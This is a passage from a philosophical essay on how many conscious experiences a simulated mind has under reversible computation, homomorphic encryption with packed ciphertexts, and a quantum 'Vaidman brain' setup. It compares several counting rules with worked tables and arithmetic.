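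The machine has to remove every stone except the last, so each of the first seven segments runs backwards as often as it runs forwards, and the eighth runs forwards once. Forward runs therefore always outnumber backward runs by one, which gives (3ⁿ + 1)/2 forward runs and (3ⁿ − 1)/2 backward runs. For eight segments (n = 3), that is 14 and 13.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
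| Forward runs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Backward runs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |

The early segments run more often because each time the machine divides a stretch in half, it must run the first half twice, once to lay the stone at the end of that half and once to remove it. Segment 1 is in the first half at all three levels, so it runs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times. This repetition lets the machine have at most four stones down at once, whereas keeping every stone would take eight.

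Here is how much experience each rule finds, measured in segments, so that 8 is one complete life:

| Rule | Run once, keep everything | Run, copy the result, undo everything | Checkpoint method | Checkpoint method with 2ⁿ segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 14 | (3ⁿ + 1)/2 |
| Two-way | 8 | 16 | 27 | 3ⁿ |
| Record | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2ⁿ |
| Once-only | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2ⁿ |

The record rule gives a count of 8 because the final state includes the person's memories of the whole life, and nothing in the machine shows that any segment ran more than once. A stricter version would count only runs that the machine never undid, which under the checkpoint method leaves only segment 8. Aaronson says three error-correcting simulations of a brain could produce three consciousnesses only if each was tied to a different set of decoherence events. A perfectly reversible machine has no such events,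 so on his view the count is zero.

The gap between the two rules' counts widens as the number of segments grows. A life cut into 1,024 segments needs only 11 stones at a time but 59,049 runs. These runs count as about 29 lives under the forward rule and about 58 under the two-way rule.

### Whether the memory budget can matter

On the forward and two-way rules, an engineer who gives the machine less memory creates more experience. This adds misery if the simulated life is miserable and happiness if it is happy. It is surprising that a hardware choice could matter this much, so the result may seem to refute both rules.

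A reversible run that has to repeat a painful stretch of computation because it lacks storage contains more than one painful experience. Similarly, a film director who runs out of storage and has to reshoot a painful stunt hurts the actor twice. The simulated person forgets the earlier runs, but forgetting a pain doesn't prevent it. Anyone who accepts that a forward run hurts even if the operator later undoes it has little reason to count only the first forward run.

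The person lives through their first segment four times and their last only once, so on the forward rule a painful childhood is worse than an equally painful old age, which is hard to accept. The rule's total also depends on what a run includes. The machine can save more memory by erasing its intermediate work on each segment as soon as it has stored the final state. Laying a stone then takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and so does lifting one, because the machine has to recompute the stored state to cancel it. All 27 runs now include a forward pass, so the forward rule's total rises from 14 to 27.

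An operator who accepts the forward rule can prevent some of these experiences. The machine reaches the end of the life on its 14th run, and the other 13 runs, five of them forward, only clear the memory. If the operator erased the memory after the 14th run instead, the machine would give off a little heat, but the person would not have to live through those five segments.

The record and once-only rules avoid these consequences here, but the once-only rule doesn't avoid them in general. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) describes a range of methods between two extremes. Bennett's method, at one extreme, has a running time that grows as roughly the 1.585th power of the original program's. Lange, McKenzie and Tapp's method, at the other, needs hardly any extra memory but takes exponential time. Instead of storing a history, it runs through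 the states from which the program would have reached the same end. Many of these states belong to pasts that the person never had. If running through them produces experience, this method adds new experiences as well as repeating old ones, so the once-only total rises too.

### The extra work of encryption

Encryption greatly increases the work a computation takes. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, timed a small program that detects credit card fraud. On a single processor thread, it took about half a millisecond in plaintext and two seconds under encryption, or about 4,000 times as long, even though the program was small enough not to need bootstrapping, the slow step that removes noise.

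At that rate, a simulated second would take over an hour. The person would still say that a second had passed, just as they would if everyone on Earth spent years computing that second on slips of paper. So the time on the operator's clock doesn't measure how much experience there is.

Bostrom's wire example suggests that an encrypted run doesn't contain more experience just because it uses more operations. If the number of operations did determine the amount of experience, an encrypted headache might contain thousands of times as much pain as a plaintext one. But the extra operations don't form thousands of independent simulations of the person. They work together to carry out each step once, and leaving some out would ruin the result, so they are more like a thicker wire than a second one.

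Counting operations would also make the amount of pain depend on how efficient the encryption was. If cryptographers found a way to run the same simulation with half the operations, half the pain would disappear, although every thought in the simulation stayed the same. Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. *TUTTI* (2026) describes bootstrapping in under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The company Belfort has released Bel-0, which De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, describes as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. It is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Some gains come from hardware and don't reduce the number of operations. Kun's colleagues ran another encrypted program on a graphics processor and found it about 50 times slower than the plaintext version on an ordinary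 processor.

A functionalist should therefore treat the overhead as a cost only.

### Many people in one ciphertext

Packing raises the opposite possibility, that one set of operations contains many experiences. *SoK* (Guan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 125 works on encrypted computing and distinguishes machines that handle one value at a time from those that handle many packed values at once, with hybrids in between. In the scheme that Kun used, a single ciphertext holds roughly 32,000 numbers. Adding two ciphertexts adds each number in one to the matching number in the other.

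An engineer could fill the positions in each ciphertext with the states of different neurons from one brain, or with one number from each of 32,000 brains. In the second case, the machine would simulate 32,000 people with the same operations it would need for one. An encrypted program has to follow the same steps whatever the data, so the same steps can simulate people with quite different thoughts.

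By Bostrom's test, the run contains 32,000 minds. Changing what one person sees changes that person's responses and leaves everyone else's the same, so the people are as independent as the two halves of the insulated computer. Moving those halves apart wasn't what made them two, so the 32,000 people can count separately even though nobody could cut the machine into pieces with one person in each. Every part of a ciphertext typically mixes all the packed numbers. The two callers in Wegloop and Vach's scheme are independent in the same way.

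Suppose the engineer fills every position with the same person, seeing the same things. This produces 32,000 experiences under the forward rule, but only one under the once-only rule. The machine does the same work however many positions are in use, so under the forward rule the engineer has multiplied the experience by 32,000 with almost no extra computation. With the checkpoint method, by contrast, extra experience required extra running time. A careless engineer might fill the positions this way just to avoid leaving them empty.

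People packed into one ciphertext normally have to share a decryption key, so anyone who can read one can read them all. Giving each person a separate key would require separate ciphertexts and a separate set of evaluation keys. For Bel-0, such a set takes up about 45 gigabytes, according to Belfort's *Current limitations*. Running a large encrypted population therefore takes the fewest resources when everyone shares a key, but this exposes all of them if the key leaks.

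### The Vaidman brain

A quantum computer can get an answer from a simulated person while hardly running the simulation. Aaronson adapted the idea from the Vaidman bomb, a thought experiment about a package that may contain a bomb, which goes off if anyone looks inside. The observer instead enters a superposition of looking and not looking, with only a small amplitude, ε, on looking. Squaring an amplitude gives a probability, so the probability of looking is ε².

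The experimenter repeats this 1/ε times. If there is no bomb, the amplitudes add up, and the experimenter ends with a substantial probability of being found in the "looking" state. If there is a bomb, it keeps interrupting the build-up, so each repetition has only an ε² probability of causing an explosion, and the total risk is about (1/ε) × ε² = ε. With ε = 0.001, there are 1,000 repetitions, each with a one in a million chance of an explosion, so the total risk is about one in a thousand. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart and can make the risk as small as they like by choosing a smaller ε.

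Now replace the package with a quantum program that simulates your brain, and ask it a yes-or-no question. Aaronson arranges things so that "yes" plays the part of the bomb. If you would say yes, the machine learns this even though it has activated the simulation with a total probability of only ε. He offers two readings. Either you were conscious only in the small fraction of the wavefunction where the simulation ran, or the entire system was conscious. (He doesn't choose between them, and his arrow-of-time condition rules out both.)

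On the first reading, a "yes" contains about a thousandth of an experience. Bostrom allows such fractions, though his came from unreliable parts. For a "no", the amplitude is about a half by the 500th repetition, so the simulation runs with a probability of about a quarter. Added up in the same way, all 1,000 repetitions come to about 300 full runs. Strangely, you would then have around 300,000 times as much experience if you answered "no", although thinking of either answer might take the same effort.

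The second reading attributes a whole experience to a system in which, most of the time, almost nothing resembling your brain is active. It is appealing because the machine outputs your real answer, so it seems that somebody must have done the thinking. Taylor relied on a similar intuition when she argued that encrypted workers must be conscious. The bomb shows why that intuition is unreliable here, since the experimenter learns that the bomb would have exploded even though it almost certainly didn't. In the same way, the machine could output what you would have said without your having been there to say it, except in that one-thousandth.

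The first reading therefore seems better, but the forward rule doesn't imply it. There were 1,000 forward runs, each in a branch of the wavefunction that has very little weight. If every branch counts in full, there were 1,000 experiences, and if branches count by weight, there was a thousandth of one. Anyone who uses the forward rule for a quantum computer has to say how they count branches, because the two answers differ by a factor of a million.

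### A painful hour, undone and run again

On an ordinary reversible computer, an operator runs an hour of pain, undoes it completely, and then runs it again and leaves the result in memory. This is how many hours of pain each step adds:

| Rule | First run | Undoing it | Second run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Record | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Once-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

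The record and once-only rules give the same total but imply very different things about what the operator should do. Under the record rule, the operator should undo the first run as soon as possible and not start the second. Under the once-only rule, undoing the first run achieves nothing, and repeating the torture a million times after the first run would do no further harm. It is very hard to believe that the millionth run is harmless when the person screams just as they did in the first.

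The −1 in the record rule's row is odd too, because it makes the pain of the first hour depend on what the operator does later. That leaves the forward and two-way rules, which disagree about whether a mind feels anything while it runs backwards. An operator who can't settle that question has a practical reason not to uncompute a painful run, since doing so might put the person through the hour again. If they need the memory, they can erase it in the ordinary way, which releases heat but adds no pain on either rule.
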